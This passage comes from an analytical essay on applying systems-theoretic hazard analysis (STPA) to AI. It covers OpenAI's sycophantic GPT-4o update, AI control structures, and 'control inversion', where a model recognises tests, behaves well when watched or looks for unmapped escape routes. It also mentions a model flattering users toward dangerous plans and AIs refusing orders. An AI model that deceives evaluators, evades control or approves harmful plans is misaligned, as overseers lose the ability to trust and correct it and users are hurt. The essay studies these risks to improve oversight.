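| Reply | *P* | *U* | Reward if *w* = 0.25 | Reward if *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.725 | 0.65 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

If two changes each move a quarter of the weight to approval, a team that tests them one at a time will see the candid reply win both times. But flattery wins when both changes are in place, because it overtakes candour once approval has about 43 per cent of the weight.

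OpenAI tested the combined model before releasing it. Its standard evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy. The company released the model because of the good test results, despite the testers' unease, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

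OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

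OpenAI acknowledged that, as well as flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays an example from Bloomberg in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of someone pretending to have an eating disorder. Neither of OpenAI's accounts describes anyone coming to harm. On that evidence, the update created a hazard, but it is unknown whether it also caused a loss.

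### What a capability list would have found

OpenAI had published a new version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April, ten days before it finished releasing the update. The framework tracks models' ability to make weapons, attack networks and improve AI, and a more flattering model is no better at any of these. OpenAI applies the framework to updates with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, so it may not have had to test this one under it.

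The previous version also covered persuasion. OpenAI removed it because the risks did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Fortune (2025) reported that the revision as a whole divided safety experts. Keeping persuasion on the list would probably not have helped in this case, because a persuasion test measures how well a model changes people's minds, while a sycophantic model mostly agrees with what they already think.

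The definition of severe harm also makes scattered injuries easy to overlook. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 100,000 of them described a plan that could seriously injure someone, and that the model's approval led one in 50 of those to go ahead. Then 5,000 people would describe such plans, and 100 serious injuries would follow. That is far below OpenAI's threshold of thousands. It is above the threshold of 50 in California's SB 53, but SB 53 counts only losses from a single incident, and these would be 100 separate incidents.

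The capability list was only partly to blame. OpenAI wrote in the framework that its other safety work covers many lesser harms, and it tested how its models answered questions about suicide and health. But the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. Someone who wants praise for a dangerous plan is not malicious, so the company's other tests didn't stop the update either.

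### Deriving the missing constraint

An analyst using STPA would begin with what ChatGPT's stakeholders value. Users value their health, savings and relationships, and the people around them value their own safety. The analyst would therefore list death, injury and ruin as losses, and could do so without knowing how language models work.

The next step is to identify hazards, which does require defining the system. The system here includes ChatGPT, its users, and the people at OpenAI who train and release it. One hazard is that ChatGPT is approving of a dangerous plan while a user is relying on its judgement about that plan. Whether anyone gets hurt then depends on conditions that OpenAI cannot control, such as whether a friend steps in.

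Inverting the hazard gives the safety constraint that ChatGPT must not approve of a plan likely to injure someone, however much the user wants it to. A second constraint is that if ChatGPT does approve, OpenAI must detect and stop this behavior before people act on the advice. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions about three days after the rollout began, which was quick for a software company, but a user about to stop taking a medicine could have done so by then.

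The table gives one unsafe control action at each of three levels. The third column lists the kind of assumptions that would explain these actions, but OpenAI has not described its staff's beliefs in this detail.

| Controller | Unsafe control action | Assumption that would explain it | Missing feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Approves of a dangerous plan | A reply that users like is a good reply | What the user did next |
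| OpenAI, in training | Adds a reward for user approval alongside other changes | Changes that help separately will help together | A measure of flattery in the combined model |
| OpenAI, at release | Releases the update despite the testers' unease | Users liked the trial version, so it is better for them | An evaluation of how the model responds to dangerous plans |

The feedback column shows a problem that is hard to see from a list of abilities. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both to help train the model and as one of the measures in its A/B tests. If users reward flattery, training on their ratings will increase it, and the increase will look like an improvement in a test that relies on such ratings.

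A larger trial of the same kind would not have solved this. It might have included more of the people who could be hurt, since at one person in 100,000, the chance that a trial of 10,000 users contains even one of them is only

$$1 - (1 - 0.00001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.095$$

or about 10 per cent. But a user who is delighted to hear that a dangerous plan is brilliant will press thumbs-up, and nobody reading the totals will know.

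Asking which of the model's abilities matter becomes useful only at this point. They include guessing what a user wants to hear, remembering earlier conversations, and writing warmly enough to earn trust. All three are selling points, so a developer listing dangerous capabilities would have had little reason to include them. The hazard arises when the model uses them to please someone who needs to hear an objection.

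### How much of this is hindsight

The right hazard is easy to derive after reading OpenAI's explanation of it. An analyst working in March 2025 would have listed many others, such as wrong medical facts, leaked conversations, and users who become dependent on the chatbot, and might have put flattery far down the list or left it out. OpenAI admitted it had not fully recognised how many people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. An analyst with the same picture of the users might have thought mainly of programmers and students, for whom a flattering chatbot is mostly a nuisance.

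OpenAI already knew that sycophancy was a risk, but it had not connected this knowledge to the people deciding whether to release the model. Its published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. Its researchers were also studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work had not yet become part of the release process.

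Losses-first analysis is good at exposing that kind of gap because the analyst has to connect each loss to a hazard, each hazard to a constraint, and each constraint to someone who enforces it and can see whether it holds. If OpenAI had written down the constraint "must not approve of dangerous plans", someone would have had to name the feedback that would show whether it held, and no such feedback existed.

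But the company could have closed the gap without a losses-first analysis by adding sycophancy to its list of evaluations, as it did after withdrawing the update. It also promised to treat personality and behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence is its testers' judgement. The episode therefore shows that a losses-first analysis could have found the problem, but not that one was necessary.

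### Whose losses count

Users in OpenAI's A/B test liked the new version, but many others complained once they had it. Some people want a chatbot that encourages them whatever they propose, and they would count a more critical one as a loss. Leveson and Thomas would let any stakeholder add any loss they find unacceptable. This stops the analyst from leaving out losses that other people care about, but it also fills the list with entries that conflict. Their handbook allows the analyst to rank the losses, but somebody still has to decide the order.

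Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, think that identifying unacceptable losses is harder for AI than for the machines STPA was first used on. Everyone agrees that an aeroplane should not crash, but people dispute which effects of AI are harmful, and the answer often depends on the setting. They write that this is currently settled largely through company policies and informal conversations among a few invited people.

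Besides withdrawing the update, OpenAI planned to give users more choice, reasoning that a single default personality cannot suit 500 million people. Users would be able to pick from several personalities, and the company was exploring ways to gather "democratic feedback" on the defaults. Choice works well when only the person choosing can be harmed, but it is a poor safeguard for someone in a manic episode, who may well pick the most flattering personality. It also does nothing for third parties. If ChatGPT encourages a man's false belief that his neighbour is spying on him, the neighbour is at risk but has no way to rate the response. A public vote on the defaults would include the neighbour, but voters would need to know about the danger, and the A/B test shows how easily a pleasant manner hides it.

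Governments can also decide which losses are unacceptable, and their answers differ from the companies'. OpenAI now uses two definitions of the worst outcomes. Its Preparedness Framework, which it wrote for its own purposes, starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. Its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law, covers risks that include more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in losses from one incident. The financial thresholds differ by a factor of at least a hundred. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that two other developers, NVIDIA and Cohere, emphasise risks specific to particular fields instead of looking only at catastrophes.

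Starting with losses cannot settle these disagreements, but it does bring them into the open. Capability lists contain the same value judgements in a less visible form. A reader who sees "cyberattacks" on a list and no entry for emotional harm may take the difference for a technical finding, when somebody decided that one loss mattered more or was easier to deal with. Rismani and colleagues concede that no method can force an analyst to be thorough. They argue that if listing the losses is the first step, an omission becomes visible and people can challenge it. Leveson and Thomas likewise tell analysts to record any losses that they deliberately leave out. (OpenAI did something similar when it explained in public why it was dropping persuasion.)

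It would be sensible for the law to name losses that every developer must include, and for each developer to publish what it has added and excluded. Lawmakers would still face hard choices, since they would be ranking harms to people who want very different things from the same product.

### Getting from losses to hazards

A list of losses can also be incomplete. This is less worrying than a gap in a list of capabilities, because a list of losses is short and most adults can review it. But new losses do appear, and few people in 2015 would have listed a lonely person's growing dependence on a chatbot.

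The greater difficulty is that the entries are so broad. "People die" is a complete description of one kind of loss and tells an engineer nothing. Leveson and Thomas warn against the same thing one level down. Analysts who write that an aircraft "experiences unsafe flight" have named no condition that anyone could prevent, and they tend to struggle with the rest of the analysis. Each step toward something testable makes the statement more useful and less complete:

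| Level | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | A person suffers serious injury | Almost nothing about injury |
| Hazard | ChatGPT approves of a dangerous plan that a user is relying on it to judge | Injuries from wrong facts, or from advice that nobody asked for |
| Constraint on one topic | ChatGPT must not approve when a user plans to stop a prescribed medicine without a doctor's advice | Every other dangerous plan |
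| Test | 500 written conversations about stopping medicines | Users who put it differently or bring it up after weeks of chatting |

Only the top row is close to complete, but an organisation can enforce only the lower rows. Capability lists are written at about the level of the third row, so an analyst who starts from losses and works down to that level has a similar problem with gaps.

Moving down the table also takes knowledge of the system. Leveson and Thomas have the analyst first draw a boundary around the parts that the designers can control, and then name hazards. The boundary is obvious for a braking system, but a general model has a different one in every product that includes it. The same model might advise nurses in one product and write advertisements in another. When Rismani and colleagues analyzed an image generator, they found that a boundary around people's "use" of it was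 too vague to show whether anyone could control a given hazard, so they drew it around the making and publishing of a particular kind of output instead.

A general model needs a separate analysis for each system built on it. OpenAI can analyse ChatGPT, which it runs itself. A hospital that builds a diagnostic assistant on the same model would have to do its own analysis, and may know little about how the model learned to behave. If a developer publishes the model's weights for anyone to download, many uses will have no analyst.

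Leveson says one strength of her approach is that engineers can start before they have a detailed design. For the April update, that would have meant writing the constraint on approval before choosing the reward signals, when OpenAI could still have changed them without redoing any work. Starting early helps less when developers don't know how people will use the system. OpenAI could not have derived a hazard about personal advice before people began asking ChatGPT for it, unless someone had predicted this use.

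### What existing frameworks already do

Capability lists are closer to this approach than the contrast suggests. Most developers' frameworks describe threat modelling, in which analysts map pathways from a model to a severe outcome, according to the *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) also describes alternatives to capability thresholds, based on the likelihood or severity of an outcome, the computing power used in training, or scenarios of how harm would occur.

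Meta has gone furthest in this direction. Its analysts choose a catastrophic outcome, work out scenarios that could cause it, and identify the abilities and tendencies a model would need to contribute. This method has had some effect on which risks Meta lists. One of its outcomes is large financial loss from fraud and extortion on a new scale, which has no threshold of its own in Anthropic's or OpenAI's policy. An analyst may reach fraud sooner by starting from financial loss than by starting from impressive technical feats.

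Meta's framework otherwise resembles the rest, covering chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of control. This is probably because Meta filters outcomes in nearly the same way as OpenAI filters capabilities. An outcome must be plausible, catastrophic, impossible without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or irremediable. Meta acknowledges that its framework excludes some catastrophic harms that unfold gradually, and says it deals with them elsewhere. The framework would also have excluded the April update, because its harms were scattered and slow. The choice of which losses to keep seems to have mattered more here than whether the analysis started from losses or capabilities.

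Meta's treatment of loss of control is closer to STPA. The company asks which of its present means of control would have to fail first, and names two: its ability to evaluate a model before release and its ability to monitor the model afterwards. It doesn't try to list the catastrophes that could follow a loss of control, many of which it considers unforeseeable. Both failures concern the whole organisation. In one scenario, for example, new model capabilities arrive faster than the company can test for them.

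In another of Meta's scenarios, a model's performance in tests consistently fails to predict how it behaves in use. This happened on a small scale with OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025. Meta's example abilities for this scenario are recognising a test and changing behaviour to pass it. The GPT-4o failure required neither, because OpenAI's tests measured the wrong thing. A developer that watched only for those two abilities would miss this more ordinary kind of failure, even though the scenario describes it.

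OpenAI's newer framework narrows a broad harm in a similar way. It covers harmful manipulation, which could in principle include flattering people into bad decisions. But its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns, whereas the flattery in April was not coordinated. The company calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may suit the problem better than testing beforehand.

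A losses-first analysis therefore adds more to existing frameworks in its later steps than in its first. Developers already think about terrible outcomes, but they seldom go on to examine the people and procedures meant to prevent those outcomes, or ask what information those people lack.

### Where the incompleteness goes

An analysis that starts from a nearly complete list of losses can still miss some of the hazards, the states that lead to those losses. Young and Leveson argue that tracing every hazard back to a short list of losses makes it easier for reviewers to find missing hazards, but that nobody can prove the list of hazards complete.

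Some gaps are further down still, among the causes of a hazard. Shell knew that a reactor explosion was unacceptable, and the hazard "pressure higher than the vessel can withstand" is easy to derive from that loss. But the company missed a cause, the reaction between ethylbenzene and the catalyst. A control on the hazard can sometimes work even when the cause is unknown, as larger relief valves might have done at Moerdijk, but the designers had sized the valves on the assumption that no runaway reaction would happen.

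Starting from unacceptable losses is still worthwhile, because a developer that keeps some general means of control can guard against a hazard it has failed to name. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy, yet it noticed the problem within three days and could restore the old model in one day. Withdrawing an update would also have worked against almost any other fault in ChatGPT's behaviour. However, it only works when the harm is slow enough to notice and possible to stop. It would not help after a model had told someone how to make a pathogen or a thief had copied its weights.

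## What systems-theoretic studies of AI have found and where the method falls short

STPA is easy to apply to OpenAI's April 2025 update now that OpenAI has explained what went wrong. Several research groups have tried the harder task of applying it to AI systems before an accident. They could use most of the method unchanged, but a trained model is hard to represent in a control structure, especially when it serves thousands of products or can anticipate what its overseers will do.

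### A sepsis alarm, an insulin pump and an image generator

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to three systems and turned what they learned into a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). A Dutch team is designing the first system, a linear regression model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies before anyone suspects it. The second, under development in Canada, uses reinforcement learning to set a diabetic patient's insulin doses without human approval. The third is a text-to-image generator that artists use for storyboards.

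The lead author relied mainly on a published paper for the sepsis alarm, met monthly with two insulin researchers for eight months, and drew on interviews and a workshop for the image generator. Each system had three control diagrams, for stages such as collecting data, developing the model and using it.

The diagrams can show how the sepsis alarm's role depends on hospital policy. If doctors are free to ignore the alarm, it is a source of feedback and the doctor is the controller. If the hospital requires doctors to act whenever it sounds, the alarm in effect controls the doctor. The software and its accuracy are the same in both cases, so a test of the model would not distinguish them. Under PHASE, analysts should therefore let a component's role change with its context.

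An audit of the alarm alone could also find its accuracy acceptable even though a doctor who trusts it too much makes a wrong diagnosis. Rismani and colleagues would trace that diagnosis back through the diagram. The cause might be a gap in the training data that nobody reported to the model's developers, a weakness in the model, a doctor's mistaken idea of what the alarm means, or two of these together.

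They describe one class of loss scenario as unique to AI, in which retraining, updates or wider use change what a system can do faster than its safeguards change. This overstates the difference from other industries, since Shell also kept relying on its 1977 test of ethylbenzene after the catalyst had changed. But an AI developer may update a model several times a year, and cannot look up the new version's abilities on a data sheet.

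The study shows that analysts can apply STPA to AI systems and get sensible results, but it provides much less evidence that doing so makes the systems safer. The researchers who adapted the method also judged how well it worked, and do not report whether any developer changed a design because of it. None of the three systems was an AI agent, meaning one that carries out long tasks on its own. The researchers also concede that "control" and "feedback" describe some relationships poorly. For example, a doctor and a programmer who set the alarm's threshold together are collaborating, and an arrow from one to the other would misrepresent that.

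STPA's later steps are harder to apply to learned behaviour. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to reinforcement learning, points out that the steps map clearly onto engineered components but need reinterpreting for a trained neural network. In the imaginary car, an analyst who asks why the controller ignored a stopped lorry can find the rule about stationary objects in the specification. A network that had learned to ignore stopped lorries would contain no such written rule, so the analyst could still write down the unsafe control action but would have to find its cause by experiment.

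STPA is also hard for newcomers. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), researchers studying public-sector algorithms asked participants only to help map the system, because the full method was too complex, and then used the map in their own STPA. This was a reasonable compromise, but it gave the people who knew the system best less say in which commands counted as unsafe.

### Sorting the causes of lost control

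Barrett and colleagues aimed to help analysts with the fourth step of STPA, the search for causes. They considered a human controller overseeing a system that contains an AI, and made a table of possible causes sorted by the part of the control loop where each arises. An analyst can go through the table much as a chemical engineer goes through HAZOP's guidewords.

| Part of the loop | Possible cause of lost control |
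|---|---|
| Rules the controller follows | Safety constraints are missing, or the controller acts too slowly for the AI |
| Controller's willingness to act | The organisation depends on the AI and will not switch it off |
| Controller's process model | People underestimate or overestimate what the AI can do |
| The AI itself | It ranks its goals differently from what the designers intended |
| Commands and feedback | Signals arrive late, incomplete or wrong |

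The entry on willingness describes a controller who knows the right command and can give it, but doesn't. No part is broken and nobody has a false belief. A company could become unwilling to turn off a model, for example, by building so much of its business on it that a day without it would be ruinous.

In another of their scenarios, an AI disobeys because it understands the system's purpose better than its controller does and can see that obeying would cause a hazard. Leveson describes operators who similarly prevented accidents by ignoring an unsuitable procedure. But a human overseer may be unable to tell whether an AI is refusing for this reason or because it has goals of its own. The table shows the resulting conflict but does not resolve it. A constraint requiring the AI always to obey would rule out the helpful refusals, while one that allows exceptions could also permit refusals that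 serve the AI's own goals.

Barrett and colleagues tried their table on an invented case, an intelligence agency whose AI agents monitor chats for bomb threats. They found the table easy to use, and many of its rows applied. This is a weak test because they wrote the table themselves and nobody analysed the case without it for comparison.

OpenAI's experience is more informative. The table, published in December 2025, includes the case of a controller who underestimates an AI and so applies safeguards meant for a weaker one. The model that broke into Hugging Face went unmonitored for much the same reason. The entry is too general for the match to count for much as a prediction, but a company that had worked through it would have had to ask how it would notice such a mistake.

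### A coding agent inside an AI company

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci and colleagues analysed a generic AI developer that uses its own coding agent internally. They count control as lost when people can no longer constrain, check, reverse or stop the AI's changes to the company's code and systems in time to prevent serious harm. They had no inside access, so they based their description of the company on published safety frameworks, risk reports, other public documents and laws.

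The researchers began with systems-theoretic early concept analysis (STECA), a method related to STPA that engineers use when a system exists only as a description. The analyst turns the description into a model of who controls what, then checks whether each control loop is complete, whether somebody is responsible for each safety task, and whether the controllers coordinate. If the description lacks this information, the analyst records a gap instead of guessing.

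The model had 21 rows, and Carlucci and colleagues found about 50 points on which it was incomplete or inconsistent. The documents describe everyday safeguards, such as monitoring and code review, in some detail. They are much vaguer about who decides what those safeguards should do. Four control actions have no named executor:

- keeping the policy on access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risks and summarising them every quarter
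- pausing, restricting or rerouting the AI's work
- reporting incidents

The documents also name someone who can widen the AI's deployment before an audit is complete, but nobody who can narrow it.

Carlucci and colleagues do not claim that these jobs go undone. Somebody at OpenAI was evidently able to halt work on Astra in the summer of 2026, whatever the public documents said about who could do so. The gaps matter more to outsiders, because a regulator who does not know whose job it is to restrict a model cannot check whether that person has the information, time and independence to do it. Outsiders have particularly good reason to expect a clear answer about who is responsible for risk assessments and quarterly summaries, since these correspond to legal obligations.

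The researchers used only three controllers in the STPA itself: the company's safety and security staff, its software engineers, and the coding agent. They listed six losses and eight hazards. One hazard is that the safeguards no longer match what the model can do. An unsafe control action that leads to this hazard is the safety staff ordering the agent to stop too late. This can happen without anyone making a mistake, because the warning may wait in a queue or the company's procedure may require several people to agree.

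A small calculation shows how much such delays can matter. If an agent makes *r* changes a minute, a warning takes *t*<sub>w</sub> minutes to reach someone, and the decision takes *t*<sub>d</sub> minutes, the number of changes made before the agent stops is

$$n = r \times (t_w + t_d)$$

With two changes a minute, a warning after 30 minutes and a decision after 15, the agent makes 90 changes. Halving the decision time reduces this to 75, and halving the warning time instead reduces it to 60. If a faster model doubles *r*, the total doubles even though every safeguard works as before. These figures are invented, and most of the changes would presumably be harmless. Still, testing the model alone could not reveal the delay, because it arises within the company.

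A good auditor might have found some of these gaps without STPA, for example by asking who was responsible for pausing the AI. Carlucci and colleagues ruled out FMEA on principle and did not try it. They also declined to rank their findings, because they had no operational records from which to judge how likely or severe each problem was.

### Safe models or safe systems

These studies support Leveson's view that safety is a property of whole systems. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) apply this view to AI by contrasting "safe AI" with "safe use of AI". Pursuing safe AI means trying to make the model itself trustworthy, while pursuing safe use means treating the model as an untrusted black box and surrounding it with checks, so that an error or a bad intention in the model does not become an accident. Bloomfield and Rushby think that making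 opaque models trustworthy, or "aligning" them, is intractable.

In a self-driving car, Bloomfield and Rushby's approach has the AI recognise objects and propose a path, while a simpler program that engineers understand completely rejects any path that would bring the car too close to something. They accept that this gets harder as AI does more of the work. A chatbot that writes reports and software has no equivalent of a minimum distance, and the checker will probably have to be another AI. Bloomfield and Rushby want such checkers to differ in design from the model they check and to be demonstrably more reliable, which is hard to achieve when that model is among the best available.

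Dobbe, who worked on PHASE, introduced Leveson's ideas to AI policy in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), Dobbe applies Leveson's distinction between reliability and safety to models. An accurate face-recognition system is dangerous in the hands of someone who wants to persecute a minority, and a wrong weather forecast is usually harmless to pilots who know how to correct it. Dobbe calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron and suggests that many safety-critical jobs should go to simpler systems built for the purpose.

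The case is strongest for misuse that looks innocent. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, use the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The text of the email may be only a reminder about a deadline. The harm is on the linked page, which the model has no access to. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write ordinary ones, so Narayanan and Kapoor would rather rely on the scanners that check links and incoming mail.

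Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions, including sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. Instructions for making a nerve agent are arguably another, because no hospital, school or shop needs its chatbot to provide them. Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that choosing between them takes skill.

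Much of the disagreement comes from confusing whether a loss can occur with where engineers should put a safeguard. Whether a loss can occur depends on the whole system, as the sepsis alarm shows. Where to put a safeguard is a practical matter, and the model is sometimes the best place. Engineers still improve pressure vessels, even though a stronger vessel does not make a chemical plant safe. Bloomfield and Rushby's advice to stop trying to align models would follow only if the outside checks were good enough without alignment. They also wrote in October 2025 that human-level AI was remote, but the cryptographic flaws that models found in 2026 make it riskier to plan around systems only a little more capable than those of 2025.

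### One model in thousands of products

The dispute matters most in practice when a developer sells a general model to other companies. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) describes a small number of developers whose models end up in millions of systems. Each product has its own users, warnings and staff, so it has its own control structure, and the developer never sees most of that structure.

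A component that worked well in one system can be unsafe in another. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem in its 737 MAX was acceptable because it had worked well in a military tanker. The subsystem differed in important ways in the airliner, and Boeing did not tell the pilots. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Similarly, a language model that has worked well in a drafting tool for lawyers could be unsafe in a hospital.

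Analysing every product separately is more feasible than it sounds. In the comparison with FMEA on image generators, each STPA took roughly 12 hours. At that rate, 10,000 products would take 120,000 hours, or more than 60 years of one person's work, but each company would need only a day and a half for its own product. Serious analyses would take longer, but the main obstacle is incomplete knowledge. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), users understand best how they will use a system but may not know the limitations its developers found, and nobody in the chain from developer to user has a complete picture.

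Harms also become harder to trace to their source. Rismani and colleagues count traceability among the main benefits of PHASE, and tracing works well when one team can inspect the data, the model and the clinic. But *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that once another company has retrained a general model or built it into a larger application, nobody can cleanly divide the result into parts and say who is responsible for each.

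STAMP partly addresses this problem because it does not require a controller to see everything below it. A regulator can constrain a chemical company without a diagram of every valve, and a model developer can treat the companies that buy its model as a process to control. It can set conditions of use, publish what the model does badly, require incident reports and cut off a customer. The developer still needs good feedback to use these controls well. Davis and colleagues describe how Anthropic withdrew access to its Claude model without warning from Belo, an Argentine financial company, disrupting more than 60 accounts. Belo could appeal only through an online form. If a developer cut off a product that nurses relied on in the same way, the safeguard itself could cause harm.

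A developer who cared only about systems would give up model-level safeguards, the only ones that reach every product, including those the developer knows nothing about. If companies add an adequate filter against some dangerous request to 95 per cent of 10,000 products, 500 products remain without one. A refusal trained into the model covers all 10,000, although a flaw in it also affects all 10,000 at once. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes the corresponding legal argument that preventing a model from revealing sensitive training data is more reliable at the source than in each product.

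*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) suggests a sensible division of safety work. Most companies that build on a model, such as the maker of a language-learning app, need not do the safety work of a leading AI developer. A company whose coding assistant is much more capable than the underlying model should take on some of that work, because it added the capability. The developer should test its model with common tools attached and tell customers what those tests did and did not cover.

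Few assessments of AI cover the whole system. Davis and colleagues cite a count in which more than 57 per cent of measures for responsible AI assessed the model and only 3 per cent the full system. They screened 4,259 documents for audits that examine how an AI system's parts fit together and with their surroundings, and found 58. Almost two-thirds of those proposed an approach without applying an existing one. Their search ended in November 2024, so it missed the recent growth in AI agents. But *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) identifies the same gap, with evaluators testing models or finished applications and overlooking how the components between them interact.

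Barrett and colleagues propose that researchers collect common types of control structure, each with a public table of ways to lose control. A small company could find the type closest to its product, perhaps "AI advises a professional who decides", and adapt the table. That would save work and spread knowledge that no single customer has. But the collection would be another list, and it might not cover a product that combined two types in a new way.

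### What the analysts could not know

The results of all these analyses depend on who did them. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other people working from the same documents would plausibly draw a different control structure and find different hazards. They see this as normal for such methods, whose purpose is to make judgements open to inspection. That is a fair defence of using one analysis to start a discussion, but another team should not expect to reproduce the count of "about 50" gaps. Rismani and colleagues recommend that several analysts with different backgrounds compare their results.

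The existing studies are not fully independent of one another. Fillingham worked on both loss-of-control studies, and Moon worked on both PHASE and the review of audits. Carlucci and colleagues used one copy of a language model to generate candidate loss scenarios for their STPA and another to sort them into types. They warn that this can skew which scenarios people consider. If analysts use the same few models for this work, even separate teams may overlook the same scenarios.

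Public documents describe how a company intends to work, which may differ from what it does. At Moerdijk, a diagram based on Shell's design documents would have shown about twice the real flow of nitrogen. An AI company's documents may likewise describe human review of an agent's code without specifying how long the reviewer has. An analysis based on public documents can also miss good safeguards that a company keeps secret. Carlucci and colleagues recommend that developers give full operating data to an auditor in confidence and publish only summaries, which would protect details that an attacker could use.

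Even full access would not guarantee a complete analysis. Barrett and colleagues say they know of no hazard analysis technique that is certain to find every hazard or every route to loss of control. A finished STPA of an AI system is therefore good evidence about the problems it lists, but it does little to show that there are no others.

### When the controlled process can model its controller

In most systems that engineers analyse, only the controller has a model of the other party. A reactor, for example, has no beliefs about its operator. Barrett and colleagues point out that an advanced AI may have a model of the people overseeing it, and could use that model to shape what they see. In an extreme case, which they call control inversion, the AI ends up controlling its overseers.

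Feedback then means something different. A dirty temperature sensor misleads at random, or at least without regard to what the operator will do next. An AI that wanted to avoid correction could behave well whenever it judged that someone was watching. Suppose that a developer thinks there is a probability *p* that a model has some harmful tendency. A test would expose the tendency with probability *d* if the model did not recognise it as a test. The model recognises it with probability *q*, and then behaves well. If harmless models always pass, the probability that a model which passes is harmful is

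$$P = \frac{p\,[1 - d(1-q)]}{p\,[1 - d(1-q)] + (1-p)}$$

The table uses *p* = 10 per cent and *d* = 90 per cent.

| Chance that the model recognises the test | Chance that it is harmful after passing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.8% |
| 80% | 8.4% |
| 100% | 10% |

A pass is strong reassurance if the model never recognises the test, but uninformative if it always does. The developer's process model may also be wrong about which row applies, because a model that can recognise tests may be able to hide that it does.

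STPA is still useful, because engineers have always had to include people in their diagrams, and some employees learn what their manager checks and take advantage of it. Barrett and colleagues add that a chief executive already controls an organisation that collectively knows far more than any one person. STPA also assumes the worst case, so an analyst can ask whether a constraint would hold if the feedback were deliberately false. The functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), which Carlucci and colleagues used to study how controls weaken through ordinary work, is less suited to analysing deliberately false feedback because it assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions.

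The comparison with employees has limits, as Barrett and colleagues also recognise. An AI may act far faster than its overseers and may be able to deceive on a much larger scale than a dishonest clerk. The diagram is a further difficulty, because an analyst can examine only the arrows drawn on it. Unlike a reactor, a capable AI with a reason to escape control might look for a route missing from the diagram, and it might be better at finding one than the analyst. The four prompts would still work for every command in the diagram, but the analyst would have much less reason to be confident in the diagram as a whole.

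Barrett and colleagues leave open the case of human-level and superhuman AI, noting that there can be no evidence about it yet. The objection seems manageable for systems less capable than their overseers if some of the feedback comes through channels the AI cannot influence. For systems much more capable than their overseers, STPA could still describe what control would require, but nobody could rely on it to show that they had achieved control.

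### Showing that control is inadequate

Barrett and colleagues argue that modelling a control structure could be useful even if none could contain a superhuman AI, because it could show designers that the system they are planning is uncontrollable and so should not be built. Rismani and colleagues likewise think that mapping who does and does not have control could help identify inherently unsafe systems.

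The reply is a good one because an incomplete analysis can still show that a control structure is inadequate. One credible route to a loss is enough, whereas showing that the structure is safe would require ruling out every route, which nobody can do. For example, if the only evidence that an AI is obeying a constraint comes from the AI's own reports, an analyst doesn't need to find every other flaw to conclude that the constraint has no independent check.

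An analyst who rejects one control structure has not shown that all of them would fail, so the developer can add an independent monitor and ask for another analysis. A general result would need an argument that covers every design, for example that the task requires decisions faster than any person can review and that no automatic checker is trustworthy enough to replace the person. STPA can help an analyst state those premises but can't prove them. In practice, it may be more useful for shifting the burden of proof, so that the developer has to produce a control structure that survives criticism before building the system.

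Barrett and colleagues are not entirely consistent about this use. Elsewhere they write that their framework is not meant for deciding whether developers should train or deploy more capable systems. Someone else would have to make that decision and would need the authority to stop the work or restrict the system. Carlucci and colleagues found no one named for that job, among others, in the public documents they examined.

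## Migration toward the boundary of safe operation and why fixed lists go stale

A hazard analysis describes a system as it was, or was planned to be, on one date. Afterwards the people in it find quicker ways of working, drop checks that never seem to catch anything, and take on more than planned. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) argued that such adjustments explain many large accidents better than a list of errors and broken parts does. Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, began by designing control systems for hazardous plants. He learned from accident records that equipment design was only part of the problem, so he went on to study operators, managers and regulators.

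### Three boundaries

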